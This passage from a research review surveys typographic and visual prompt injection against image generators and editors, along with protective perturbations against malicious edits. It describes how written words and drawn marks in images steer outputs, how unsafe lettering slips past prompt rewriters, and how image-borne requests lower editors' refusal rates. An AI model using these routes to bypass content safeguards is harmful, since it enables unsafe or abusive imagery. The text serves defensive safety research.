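Tests of other recent erasure methods still focus on text. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) acknowledges that image-guided inputs can recover erased concepts but measures robustness with adversarial prompts. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) also tests learned embeddings and noise injected during generation. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends erasure to newer transformer models and discusses robustness to adversarial prompts. Chatthee and colleagues apply their method to FLUX but test its robustness only with text-based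 attacks. None of these studies reports how often an erased concept returns when a FLUX-type editor receives a picture of it. The success rates for image inputs come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, where the picture only sets the starting latent. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the reference image stays available through joint attention at every denoising step, which could make erasure by name even less effective.

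## Words and drawn instructions inside the image

Most of the image attacks described so far depend on pixels chosen by an optimization procedure. Writing inside an image can also change what a model generates, and anyone with a basic image editor can add it. Generators that rely on CLIP's image encoder tend to draw whatever a written word names, because the encoder represents the word and the thing similarly. Newer image-editing models can interpret writing and drawn marks as instructions, as their developers intended.

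### Why CLIP confuses words with things

If someone writes "bicycle" across a photograph of a teapot, CLIP's embedding of the photograph moves towards that of a bicycle. CLIP's training probably encourages this. The training loss has no term that distinguishes an object from its written name, and captions for pictures of shop signs, book covers and packaging often repeat the visible words, so reading those words helps the encoder match pictures to captions.

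In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where CLIP picks up written words. CLIP's image encoder splits a picture into patches and gathers information from them in a summary token that represents the whole picture. Hufe and colleagues wrote false labels on photographs from 100 categories, then trained two simple classifiers on the summary token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word.

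Information about the object increased gradually across the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the second classifier identified the word correctly more than 99 per cent of the time in every model tested. The summary token therefore contains information about both the object and the word, and a caption that matches either can get a high score.

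### From a written word to a drawn object

In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether written words also affect image generators. They wrote words on 1,000 portraits and prompted the generators only to give each portrait the look of a faded film photograph. They tested UnCLIP (the design behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2) and IP-Adapter combined with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. All of these receive the portrait through CLIP's image encoder and date from 2024 or earlier.

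The table gives the CLIP score between the output and the word "hat". In the last column, the lettering was almost the same black as the border behind it, so a viewer would hardly notice it.

| Generator | No lettering | Visible "hat" | Nearly invisible "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLIP | 17.44 | 23.84 | 17.75 |
| IP-Adapter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.52 | 22.06 | 16.32 |
| IP-Adapter, SDXL | 17.59 | 21.96 | 17.94 |
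| IP-Adapter, FLUX.1-dev | 17.91 | 22.89 | 21.46 |

Visible lettering raised the score by 4 to 6 points on every generator. Nearly invisible lettering raised it by 1 point on average, but almost all of that increase came from FLUX.1-dev. A second prompt, which asked for a figure on a stage, gave the same pattern. On average, 10-point lettering had no effect, while 15-point lettering had most of the effect of 25-point lettering. The position of the words made little difference.

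The CLIP score is a questionable measure here because CLIP also responds to written words. The score could rise even if a generator copied the lettering into its output without drawing a hat. But copying is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Nouns such as "hat" and "flower" raised the score by 5.3 points on average, while adjectives such as "tired" raised it by 1.2 and verbs such as "cry" by 1.8. Copied lettering should have raised the score by similar amounts for all three kinds of word. Running an object detector on outputs with the lettering covered would have settled the question, but Cheng and colleagues used only the CLIP score and a general measure of how much the outputs changed.

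Stable Diffusion 3 receives the input picture through a latent encoder (a variational autoencoder, or VAE) instead of CLIP's image encoder, and its scores were nearly identical with and without lettering. A latent encoder records what the letters look like, but it isn't trained on captions that would connect the shape of the word "hat" with hats. Stable Diffusion 3 also differs from the other generators in other ways, but the type of denoiser probably doesn't explain the result, because FLUX.1-dev is also a diffusion transformer and responded strongly to lettering when the picture came through CLIP.

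Cheng and colleagues ran the harmless prompt through five text filters, and none flagged it. When the word written in the image was sexual, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 16.6 per cent of the outputs on average. Cheng and colleagues call this a defence rate, but that is accurate only if every output was unsafe, and they do not report how many were.

### Written instructions and a prompt that says to ignore them

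The most obvious defence is to tell the model to ignore any writing in the image. In *Not Just Text*, adding "ignore text" to the prompt left the average scores almost unchanged. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, using short written instructions instead of single words and the prefix "ignore the text in the image". The table gives CLIP scores for two harmless instructions, asking for a hat or glasses. The first column is a general baseline from pictures without lettering.

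| Generator | No lettering | Hat | Hat, with prefix | Glasses | Glasses, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLIP | 16.79 | 23.57 | 23.75 | 20.12 | 20.00 |
| IP-Adapter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.33 | 21.94 | 22.09 | 16.55 | 16.99 |
| IP-Adapter, SDXL | 17.27 | 22.78 | 21.76 | 20.24 | 19.84 |
| IP-Adapter, FLUX.1-dev | 17.41 | 23.09 | 23.46 | 22.07 | 24.45 |

In five of the eight comparisons, the score rose with the prefix. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models give instructions in an image higher priority than the text prompt, but the design of the generators offers a simpler explanation. In IP-Adapter, the CLIP image encoder never receives the prompt, so the prefix can't change how it encodes the picture. The denoiser receives the words "ignore the text in the image" as part of a description of what to draw, and it was trained on captions, which rarely contain such commands.

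Language models that answer questions about images gained more from the prefix. When the image contained an instruction to answer "sorry", GPT-4o complied in 60.0 per cent of cases without the prefix and 12.0 per cent with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 66.5 to 50.0 per cent. These models process the prefix and the image together and are trained to follow instructions, so the prefix can affect how they treat text in the image.

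A model can read an instruction without following it. Smaller models in the same study transcribed the written instructions accurately but almost never obeyed them. Susceptibility often increased with model size, although in two of the four model families it fell for the largest version.

The evidence on commercial image generators is limited. Cheng and colleagues show examples in which writing affected the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina, and they mention that Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted it. They give no success rates for any of the four.

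In the GPT-4 and Dreamina examples, a full instruction had more influence than a single word. The open generators seem to respond about equally to both. The written word "hat" alone gave an average score of about 23 in the 2024 study, and a full instruction asking for a hat gave about the same score in the 2025 study. This comparison is rough because the lettering differed in size and number of copies. The similar scores fit the idea that CLIP-based generators respond mainly to the noun, while the commercial systems may have processed the whole sentence as a request.

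### Removing the heads that read

A more direct remedy is to stop CLIP from passing on written words. Each layer of its image encoder contains several attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the picture. For each head, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the summary token's attention went to lettering,

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in L} a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the attention that the summary token gives to patch $t$ and $L$ is the set of patches with lettering. If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the patches and 0.3 of that goes to lettering, its score for the picture is 0.75. The rest of its attention goes to the summary token itself. Hufe and colleagues added up these scores over 10,000 photographs with writing at the bottom. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network.

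The method, also called Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest score down and blocks each one from writing to the summary token if this improves accuracy on falsely labelled photographs. It stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by one percentage point. It blocked at most 10.1 per cent of the heads and needs no retraining.

In another experiment, Hufe and colleagues left the heads in place and changed only where they attended. The false labels became less effective when attention moved away from the patches and more effective when it moved towards them. This is good evidence that these heads cause the confusion. Showing that they attend to lettering would not be enough, because a head could do that without passing on the lettering's content.

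Across five sizes of CLIP, accuracy on falsely labelled photographs rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on the ordinary versions changed by less than one point. Results were similar for photographs of real handwritten or printed labels. On one set of these, the accuracy of a middle-sized model rose from 54.4 to 71.0 per cent.

These results are all for classification, and Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify on an image generator. They warn that IP-Adapters also use patch tokens, which still contain the written words after Dyslexify is applied. This concern applies most clearly to the Plus variant. Dyslexify is more likely to work with the standard IP-Adapter, which uses a single embedding.

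Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that Hufe and colleagues used for comparison, would not help either variant. It adds a learned token to the captions but leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an IP-Adapter would still receive the same misleading features. In classification, it did much better than Dyslexify on one set of real photographs and worse on two others.

It is unclear how well Dyslexify would hold up against an attacker who knows about it. Hufe and colleagues argue that testing this isn't feasible, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimize the choice of written words. An attacker could still try different fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever worked best.

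### Lettering that changes the rest of the scene

Words can also have an unwanted effect when a user asks for them to appear in the output. Suppose the prompt describes a bus station with a large sign that says "A brown leather suitcase by the door". The model may also put a suitcase in the station. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this rendered-text semantic leakage. The quoted words come from the prompt, not an input picture, and in a diffusion transformer every output position can attend to them, including those outside the sign.

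Li and colleagues tested four open models and two commercial ones, GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2. They wrote 60 harmless goals, such as adding a dog, dressing a person in a red jacket or turning the scene into a watercolour. Each goal appeared only as text in the image, in three phrasings and two surrounding scenes, which gave 360 images per model.

To avoid the weakness of the earlier CLIP-based tests, they first found the lettering in each output and blurred or covered it. A vision-language model then judged whether the goal was visible in what remained, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as leakage. Compared with human judgements, 97 per cent of the cases counted as leakage were correct, and the test caught 82 per cent of real cases.

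| Model | Requested words rendered | Average leakage score | Goals that leaked at least once in six tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 55.6% | 0.64 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57.3% | 0.54 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 73.7% | 0.38 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74.0% | 0.38 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92.1% | 0.73 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 94.3% | 0.67 | 98.3% |

The last column is a suitable measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates what an ordinary user would experience. If each request had an independent 40 per cent chance of leaking, about 95 per cent of goals would leak at least once in six tries. The average score is a better guide to ordinary use, and it is still high for the two commercial models.

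The surrounding scene does not explain the result. Li and colleagues repeated the requests with a meaningless word or neutral text as the lettering, and the goals then scored no higher than 0.5. They also measured the effect with CLIP. If the covered picture has a similarity of 0.26 to the requested words, and the two control pictures have 0.19 and 0.17, the lettering accounts for

$$0.26 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.19 + 0.17) = 0.08.$$

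The actual averages were between 0.05 and 0.08, and positive for every model.

Better lettering doesn't prevent leakage. The commercial models wrote the key words correctly in 92 per cent of their strong cases and drew the object as well. The open models misspelled or omitted the key words in about three quarters of theirs, so they may have drawn the suitcase because they could not write the word.

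Users may want some of this behaviour. A few of the test prompts asked for a picture with a caption, and a caption normally describes its picture. Leakage is more clearly a fault when the words on a sign change an unrelated scene around it. Li and colleagues found leakage in less suitable scenes too, though it was weaker than in scenes that suited the words.

The security problem arises when an otherwise harmless prompt asks for lettering that describes unsafe content. Many services have a language model rewrite prompts before generation, which can remove unsafe requests, but lettering is difficult to rewrite because the user has asked for those exact words. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompts, four open models produced unsafe images for 52.5 per cent of the prompts with unsafe lettering, compared with 34.5 per cent of prompts from five collections of direct unsafe requests. The test did not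 include the commercial models.

Blocking such prompts may be easier than rewriting them. Before any rewriting, two text classifiers together flagged 98.3 per cent of the prompts with unsafe lettering. But a service that refused every flagged prompt might also refuse requests for a legitimate warning sign or a film poster. Li and colleagues instead propose that model owners limit the influence of the quoted words on the rest of the picture during the early denoising steps. They tried this on FLUX-2-dev and describe it as preliminary.

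### Marks that editors are meant to obey

Many current image editors let users draw on a picture to show what they want. Someone might circle a lamp and write "make this blue" beside it, which is often easier than describing the lamp's position in words. Making the lamp blue is the correct response. The security question is whether the editor refuses harmful requests drawn or written on an image as reliably as it refuses them in a text prompt.

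*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces IESBench, a collection of 1,054 images in 15 categories of harm, from violations of individual rights to risks for society as a whole. Each image conveys a harmful editing request with the text prompt left empty. Each request also has a written version, so it can be tested in both forms.

Hou and colleagues' main measure, which they call the attack success rate, is the share of requests that an editor does not refuse. It doesn't measure whether the output was harmful. They also report a high-risk share, which is closer to what other studies mean by attack success. It counts outputs that carried out a valid edit and that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rated at least 4 out of 5 for harm. On a sample of outputs, the high-risk share was 75.0 per cent by Gemini's ratings and 75.1 per cent by human evaluators' ratings.

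The direct comparison between text and images used about a fifth of the collection and four commercial editors.

| Editor | Refused, text request | Refused, image request | High-risk, text request | High-risk, image request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 53.2% | 28.3% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 51.2% | 15.6% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (online) | 11.2% | 3.9% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
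| Seedream 4.5 | 6.8% | 6.3% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro refused far fewer requests when they came as images rather than text, and more of the outputs were seriously harmful. The other two editors refused few requests in either form, so attackers had little to gain from using an image. Even the two stricter editors refused only about half of the text requests in this collection, although Hou and colleagues write that these editors can reject most of them.

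Across all 1,054 images, GPT Image 1.5 accepted 70.3 per cent of the requests and Nano Banana Pro accepted 80.9 per cent. But GPT Image 1.5 accepted 95.7 per cent of requests to tamper with copyright marks, compared with 41.3 per cent for Nano Banana Pro. Both accepted nearly every request to tamper with evidence.

The open models, run without a separate safeguard, accepted every request. Their high-risk shares were 70.6 per cent for BAGEL, 84.6 per cent for FLUX.2 [dev] and 90.3 per cent for a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit. BAGEL's share was the same as Nano Banana Pro's, even though Nano Banana Pro refused almost a fifth of the requests. An editor that interprets drawn requests more accurately carries out more of those it accepts, so weaker models are safer partly because they misread the marks.

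### Reasoning about the request before editing

Hou and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no retraining. It prompts the vision-language model inside Qwen-Image-Edit to reason in words about whether the edited image would be safe, and stops the edit if the answer is no. The model's safety training mostly concerns language, so putting the request into words is meant to make that training apply.

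With the defence, the local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit accepted 66.9 per cent of the requests instead of all of them. The high-risk share fell from 90.3 to 61.7 per cent, which is between GPT Image 1.5, at 52.0 per cent, and Nano Banana Pro, at 70.6 per cent. The defence reduced the acceptance rate for copyright tampering to 28.3 per cent, but in one category it blocked nothing. Hou and colleagues explain that the defence works less well against fabricated or misleading content because recognizing such content takes extensive and current knowledge of the world.

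A separate test mixed harmful requests with harmless pictures that also contained drawn marks. The defence recognized 75 per cent of the harmful requests. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, it recognized only about half, which is close to guessing. The 75 per cent is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the defence stopped only 33 per cent of harmful requests. Chance can't explain the gap, because even the smaller test included about 100 harmful requests. The two experiments may have used different settings.

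Hou and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, because the service needs no second model and the existing one reuses its encoding of the picture and prompt. Generating the reasoning still adds some time to every edit.

The other drawback is that the defence can refuse harmless edits. Hou and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 75.7 per cent, a measure of how well the defence separates harmful from harmless requests. If they calculated it from yes-or-no decisions, it is the average of the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests allowed. The second share would then be about 76 per cent, and the defence would wrongly refuse almost a quarter of harmless edits, which would matter more to most users than a short delay.

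### Misread pictures and missing refusals

The CLIP results clearly show misalignment in the encoder, but the IESBench results have a different cause. The text prompt in IESBench is empty, so no written instruction competes with the picture, and the editors often interpreted the picture correctly. In the comparison of text and image requests, Nano Banana Pro produced valid edits for 83.9 per cent of the image requests and 47.3 per cent of the text requests. It refused fewer of the image requests and carried out nearly all of those it accepted.

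This supports Hou and colleagues' view that safety measures concentrate on text and do not carry over fully to pictures. The gain from reasoning in words also supports it, since the vision-language model evidently had the information it needed to recognize many harmful requests. Hou and colleagues also suggest that marked-up pictures are unlike most of the training data and harder for safeguards to interpret. In that case, the system would have an internal mismatch after all, between a component that can process the marks well enough to edit the picture and another that fails to recognize the harm.

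Outside testers cannot easily tell which of these explanations applies to a commercial service. A refusal may come from the editing model's training or from a separate filter that only receives text, and the developer would have to fix a different component in each case. Testers could learn more by submitting each picture together with an exact written version of its request. If refusals rose to the rate for text alone, the service would be able to recognize the harm but would not be applying the same check to pictures. If refusals stayed low, the picture would be weakening a safeguard that works on text.

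The distinction also affects which remedies are suitable. Blocking the attention heads that process text in images, as Dyslexify does, could help a generator that uses a reference image only for its appearance. But the same change could stop an editor from following drawn instructions, a feature that people use.

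## Protecting photographs by making editors ignore the prompt

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), which introduced PhotoGuard, calls adding a protective perturbation to a photograph "immunization." According to the paper, nobody can prevent malicious editing completely, but immunization is meant to make it require more resources.

The owner of a photograph has to protect it without knowing what edit someone will later request, so a protection that works is evidence that an image can make an editor ignore a prompt the owner never saw. Several recent tests also use current transformer-based editors.

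### What each method disturbs

The simpler version of PhotoGuard attacks the latent encoder. It changes the photograph $x$ into $x'$ within the perturbation budget so as to minimize

$$\lVert E(x') - E(x_{\text{grey}}) \rVert,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $x_{\text{grey}}$ is a plain grey picture. The editor then receives a latent closer to that of a blank image, whatever the prompt. A second version works through the whole denoising process and costs far more. On Stable Diffusion 3, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, measured about 8 seconds per picture for the first version and 311 for the second.

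*EditShield* (2023) also disturbs the latent, but only pushes it away from the original. If the original latent is (2, 1) and the grey image's latent is (0, 0), PhotoGuard pushes the latent toward (0, 0). EditShield could equally push it to (4, 2), which is just as far from (2, 1).

Both methods date from when editors used U-Nets. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) turned to diffusion transformers in *DeContext as Defense*. They first tried an ordinary attack on FLUX.1 Kontext, choosing the perturbation that most increased the model's training loss. The attack added some blur and changed the lighting, but the face stayed clear. When they instead manually blocked attention from output positions to the reference image, the model generated a picture from the text alone.

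DeContext tries to get the same effect by altering the photograph's pixels to minimize the average share of attention that output positions give to the reference. Each optimization round samples one of 60 editing instructions, new noise and an early denoising step, so that the result does not depend on a single prompt. On portraits, it lowered face-recognition accuracy after editing by over 70 per cent.

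Shen and colleagues want the editor to follow the prompt but produce a realistic picture unrelated to the original person. If someone asks to put the person in the photograph on a beach, the editor may draw a stranger on a beach.

*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) targets the prompt's influence on U-Net models more directly. The method lowers cross-attention to the prompt in the region to be edited and raises it elsewhere. It also disturbs the denoiser's noise prediction. The optimization needs an editing prompt as input, so the photograph's owner has to guess one.

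Another approach changes what the picture seems to contain. In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a single perturbation that an owner can add to any photograph. They choose a target concept, such as a tiger. One part of the training loss makes the cross-attention outputs for altered pictures resemble those for a real picture of the target, and the other part moves them away from those for the unaltered picture. They train the perturbation only once, so an owner can protect a new photograph just by adding it.

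Lee and colleagues trained the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 10/255 and tested it on 500 generated pictures. It lowered the CLIP similarity between the original and the edited picture from 0.744 to 0.673. PhotoGuard's encoder version, which computes a separate perturbation for each picture, lowered it to 0.677 with a larger budget of 16/255. The universal perturbation also lowered the similarity on InstructPix2Pix, from 0.810 to 0.729, without being retrained. These are old models, and a lower similarity means only that the output moved away from the original.

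### VETO: attention without focus

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, try to make the editor's attention unselective. To copy a face into a new scene, output tokens have to find the reference tokens that describe the face. VETO alters the photograph so that attention spreads over many reference tokens at once. It maximizes the entropy

$$-\sum_{j} a_j \log a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight that an output token gives to reference token $j$. The objective adds up this quantity over all output tokens and includes the reverse direction, from reference tokens to output tokens.

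Suppose an output token gives four reference tokens attention weights of 0.37, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, with the rest of its attention elsewhere. The entropy over these four weights is about 0.51. Spreading the same total of 0.40 evenly, as four weights of 0.1, raises the entropy to 0.92. Four weights of 0.2 raise it to 1.29. VETO can therefore raise the entropy by spreading the attention or by increasing its total, whereas DeContext always reduces the total.

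The optimization uses an empty instruction. It also substitutes a noisy copy of the protected photograph for the unfinished output, which would normally depend on the prompt. The owner needs white-box access to the editor. Grebe and colleagues assume that the person making the edit runs an openly available model on their own computer, where no service can refuse the request.

The tests of VETO used FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit on a new collection of 300 editing tasks. Half of the tasks change something within the existing scene, such as putting a party hat on a cat, and the other half place the subject in a new scene. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the results, and people rated them separately. As in the Copying-as-Defense tests, an edit that followed the request still counted as a failure if it lost the subject's identity or came out badly damaged.

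Grebe and colleagues ran each method at budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32/255. For the main comparison, they used the budget at which each method best balanced protection against visible change. The table shows edit success rates according to Gemini, so lower rates mean stronger protection.

| Protection | FLUX.2: budget | Same scene | New scene | FIBO-Edit: budget | Same scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
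| None | – | 78.7% | 83.3% | – | 67.3% | 48.7% |
| PhotoGuard | 12/255 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 32/255 | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 32/255 | 10.7% | 24.7% |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 20.7% | 42.0% | 16/255 | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| VETO | 4/255 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 12/255 | 5.3% | 14.7% |

On FLUX.2, VETO blocked nearly every edit with the smallest budget, and EditShield blocked almost as many with twice that budget. When every method had a budget of 4/255, new-scene edits succeeded 6.0 per cent of the time with VETO, 23.3 with EditShield, 38.7 with PhotoGuard and 66.0 with DeContext. Human ratings agreed with the overall result for FLUX.2. Raters accepted 89 per cent of edits to unprotected pictures and 4 per cent of edits to pictures protected by VETO. For FIBO-Edit, they accepted 72 and 15 per cent, respectively.

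VETO did not outperform DeContext in every test. On AnyEdit, an existing collection of editing tasks, FIBO-Edit carried out 13.3 per cent of edits against VETO and 9.0 per cent against DeContext at the selected budgets. Most of the test pictures were synthetic, but on 40 real photographs edited with FLUX.2, VETO lowered the success rate from 75.0 to 2.5 per cent, which is one successful edit.

The main comparison probably understates how well DeContext works, because every method ran for 100 optimization rounds, while DeContext's developers use 800. Grebe and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800 rounds on 30 pictures per editor. Without protection, 80.0 per cent of these edits succeeded on FLUX.2 and 56.7 per cent on FIBO-Edit.

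| Budget | FLUX.2, VETO | FLUX.2, DeContext | FIBO-Edit, VETO | FIBO-Edit, DeContext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.7% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

The longer runs made DeContext much stronger on FLUX.2. At 32/255, where its success rate had been 40.0 per cent after 100 rounds, the longer run also made the perturbation much more visible. VETO still did better in nine of the ten comparisons. With only 30 pictures, each edit changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the erratic figures for DeContext on FIBO-Edit may be largely due to chance.

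### Disagreement between the tests

The Copying-as-Defense study tested two of the same methods as the VETO study and got different results. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that PhotoGuard with a perturbation budget of 12/255 hardly affected FLUX.1 Kontext, while in the VETO study the same budget cut success on FLUX.2 from 81 to 12 per cent. Perturbing the latent may do more damage in one editor than in the other.

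Two studies tested DeContext on FIBO-Edit at 12/255 and measured different success rates. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured about 60 and 66 per cent on their two sets of pictures, whereas Grebe and colleagues measured 10 per cent for edits within a scene and 29 per cent for new scenes. The editor cannot explain the difference because it was the same in both studies, but the pictures, requests, judges and numbers of rounds differed. The studies' rankings of methods are more informative than their absolute rates, though the rankings also depend on the editor.

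The two studies also leave open which change in attention works best. In Kontext's early blocks, lowering attention to the reference had almost no effect. Grebe and colleagues kept VETO's other settings but replaced its objective with one that lowers attention. Edits on FLUX.2 then succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for normal VETO and 81.0 per cent without protection. On FIBO-Edit, the rates were 29.3, 10.0 and 58.0 per cent. Lowering attention was therefore less effective than spreading it, but it still prevented many edits, even on FLUX.2, where VETO targets only the first block. VETO also changes attention in both directions and computes its gradients differently, which may explain why lowering attention worked better there than in Kontext.

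### Compression and resizing

Photographs rarely reach an editor unchanged, so Grebe and colleagues cropped, resized or compressed protected pictures before editing them with FLUX.2. The table gives the edit success rate as a percentage of the rate for unprotected pictures processed in the same way, so 100 per cent means that no protection remains. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different the protected picture looks from the original, with higher values meaning a more visible change.

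| Protection | LPIPS | Unprocessed | Cropped | Resized | Compressed | Compressed, then resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, 4/255 | 0.054 | 4% | 96% | 93% | 99% | 102% |
| VETO with EOT, 8/255 | 0.190 | 3% | 30% | 9% | 49% | 55% |
| VETO with EOT, 16/255 | 0.420 | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| DeContext, 32/255 | 0.223 | 39% | 75% | 61% | 82% | 81% |
| DeContext with EOT, 32/255 | 0.272 | 36% | 42% | 38% | 43% | 50% |

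The version of VETO that did so well in the main comparison lost nearly all its effect after any of these steps. Grebe and colleagues use the last column as a rough stand-in for the processing a social network applies to uploaded images. By that measure, the faint perturbation would not protect a photograph posted on one.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) restores much of the protection. The optimization averages its objective over randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies of the photograph, so the perturbation has to work on all of them. This makes the perturbation more visible. With a budget of 16/255, the protection withstood every kind of ordinary processing tested, but its LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, was almost eight times that of the faint version. VETO with EOT did worse against a tool designed to remove perturbations, with edits succeeding at 94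 per cent of the normal rate for a budget of 8/255 and 53 per cent for 16/255.

*PREEMPT* (2026), a benchmark of protection methods, reports more favourable results. Compression and blur had comparatively minor effects in its tests, and cropping followed by resizing did the most damage. It covers older methods such as PhotoGuard, which Grebe and colleagues left out of their processing test, and it measures semantic similarity rather than whether an edit succeeded. Lee and colleagues' universal perturbation also held up fairly well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It lowered the similarity between original and edited pictures from 0.744 to 0.673. After JPEG compression the similarity was 0.698, so about two thirds of the reduction remained.

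Resizing is a larger problem for real photographs than these tests suggest. Grebe and colleagues worked mainly with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, but people often share photographs of 10 megapixels or more. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) points out that current editors first shrink such photographs by a factor the owner does not know. If an editor reduces a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750, each remaining pixel replaces 16 original ones, and fine variations between neighbouring pixels largely average out.

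The paper's method, SRIM, covers the range of scales an editor might use and optimizes at each step for the scale where the protection is currently weakest. In tests on full-resolution photographs with popular instruction-based editors, it outperformed earlier methods even with a quarter of their perturbation budget.

### Unseen requests and unseen editors

Protections carry over to new requests better than to new editors. VETO was tested on requests that its optimization never used. When FLUX.2 made five attempts at each edit, with new starting noise each time, the share of tasks with at least one success rose only from 3.3 to 7.3 per cent under VETO. For DeContext after 100 rounds, it rose from 31.3 to 51.7 per cent.

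To handle unknown requests, SPIN starts from one known instruction, follows the edit through its first steps, then branches into four slightly different continuations and predicts where each would end. It perturbs the photograph to push all four predictions away from the normal result. On 500 pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the protection succeeded in 90 per cent of cases on Stable Diffusion 3 with the original instructions and 85 per cent with new ones. On InstructPix2Pix, the rates were 94 and 91 per cent.

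Gu and colleagues tested no editor newer than these two, so their results don't show how well the protections work against current models. Their comparison also omits the failure rate for unprotected pictures. That rate matters because PhotoGuard's encoder version seemed to improve from 58 to 67 per cent against Stable Diffusion 3 when the instructions changed, but the new requests may simply have been harder for the editor.

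Protection transfers best to new editors when they belong to the same model family as the one it was optimized on. Grebe and colleagues optimized perturbations on a compressed version of FLUX.2 and reused them on four related models: the full-precision model, a faster distilled version, a version fine-tuned for a painting style, and the smaller Klein 4B. These models carried out between 66.7 and 76.7 per cent of the edits on unprotected photographs, but only 1.3 to 6.0 per cent on protected ones.

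A single perturbation optimized on both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, with a budget of 12/255, reduced the rate of successful edits to 1.7 per cent on FLUX.2 and 7.7 per cent on FIBO-Edit. This helps a picture's owner who can guess which editors people will use and can download them, but it is not evidence that the perturbation would work on a third, unrelated editor.

Commercial services are harder to protect against. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that none of the existing immunization methods worked against closed commercial editors. It proposes a perturbation that causes a service's moderation to mistake the photograph for forbidden content, so the service refuses to edit it. The target systems include GPT-Image, Google's Nano Banana and Grok Imagine. This approach could stop an edit without affecting the image generator, but it does not protect against someone who runs an open model without moderation.

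### Blocking an edit and choosing the output

A protection works if the edit goes wrong in almost any way, but an attacker who wants the editor to draw a bowl of fruit must get exactly that result.

Let $S$ be the set of outputs that carry out the request and $T$ the set that an attacker would accept. A perturbation blocks the edit if it produces any output outside $S$, but to force the attacker's choice it must produce one inside $T$. If the two sets do not overlap, every perturbation that forces the attacker's choice also blocks the edit, while most ways of blocking the edit do not produce the attacker's choice. Blocking is therefore never harder than forcing a choice with the same editor, picture, prompt and budget.

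A photograph's owner has to prepare for any editing request, while an attacker facing a fixed prompt may know it in advance. A targeted attack might therefore achieve more than VETO does.

The universal perturbation can disrupt a picture's original content without making the editor ignore the prompt. Lee and colleagues trained one version with the footballer Ronaldo as its target. When they edited a protected picture of a bus, the model drew an unrelated human figure. Edits of a cow and a deer still followed their prompts but looked little like the original pictures. They write that the output need not closely resemble the target, because disrupting the original content is usually enough. They therefore compared the output with the original and did not count how often the target appeared.

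Copying-as-Defense comes closest to forcing a particular output on a current editor, since it is designed to make the editor copy its input, but the copies were often poor. PReMA steered outputs towards chosen pictures, but only on older models and with no stated limit on the perturbation.

The results on Kontext, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit are good evidence that an altered image can defeat a prompt that the person who altered it never saw, at least when that person has access to the editor and the file reaches it intact. They do not show that the person can choose what appears instead. To test that, researchers would have to optimize photographs towards a harmless target, such as the bowl of fruit, on the same editors and with the same budgets, and count how often the target appears in response to requests not used in the optimization.
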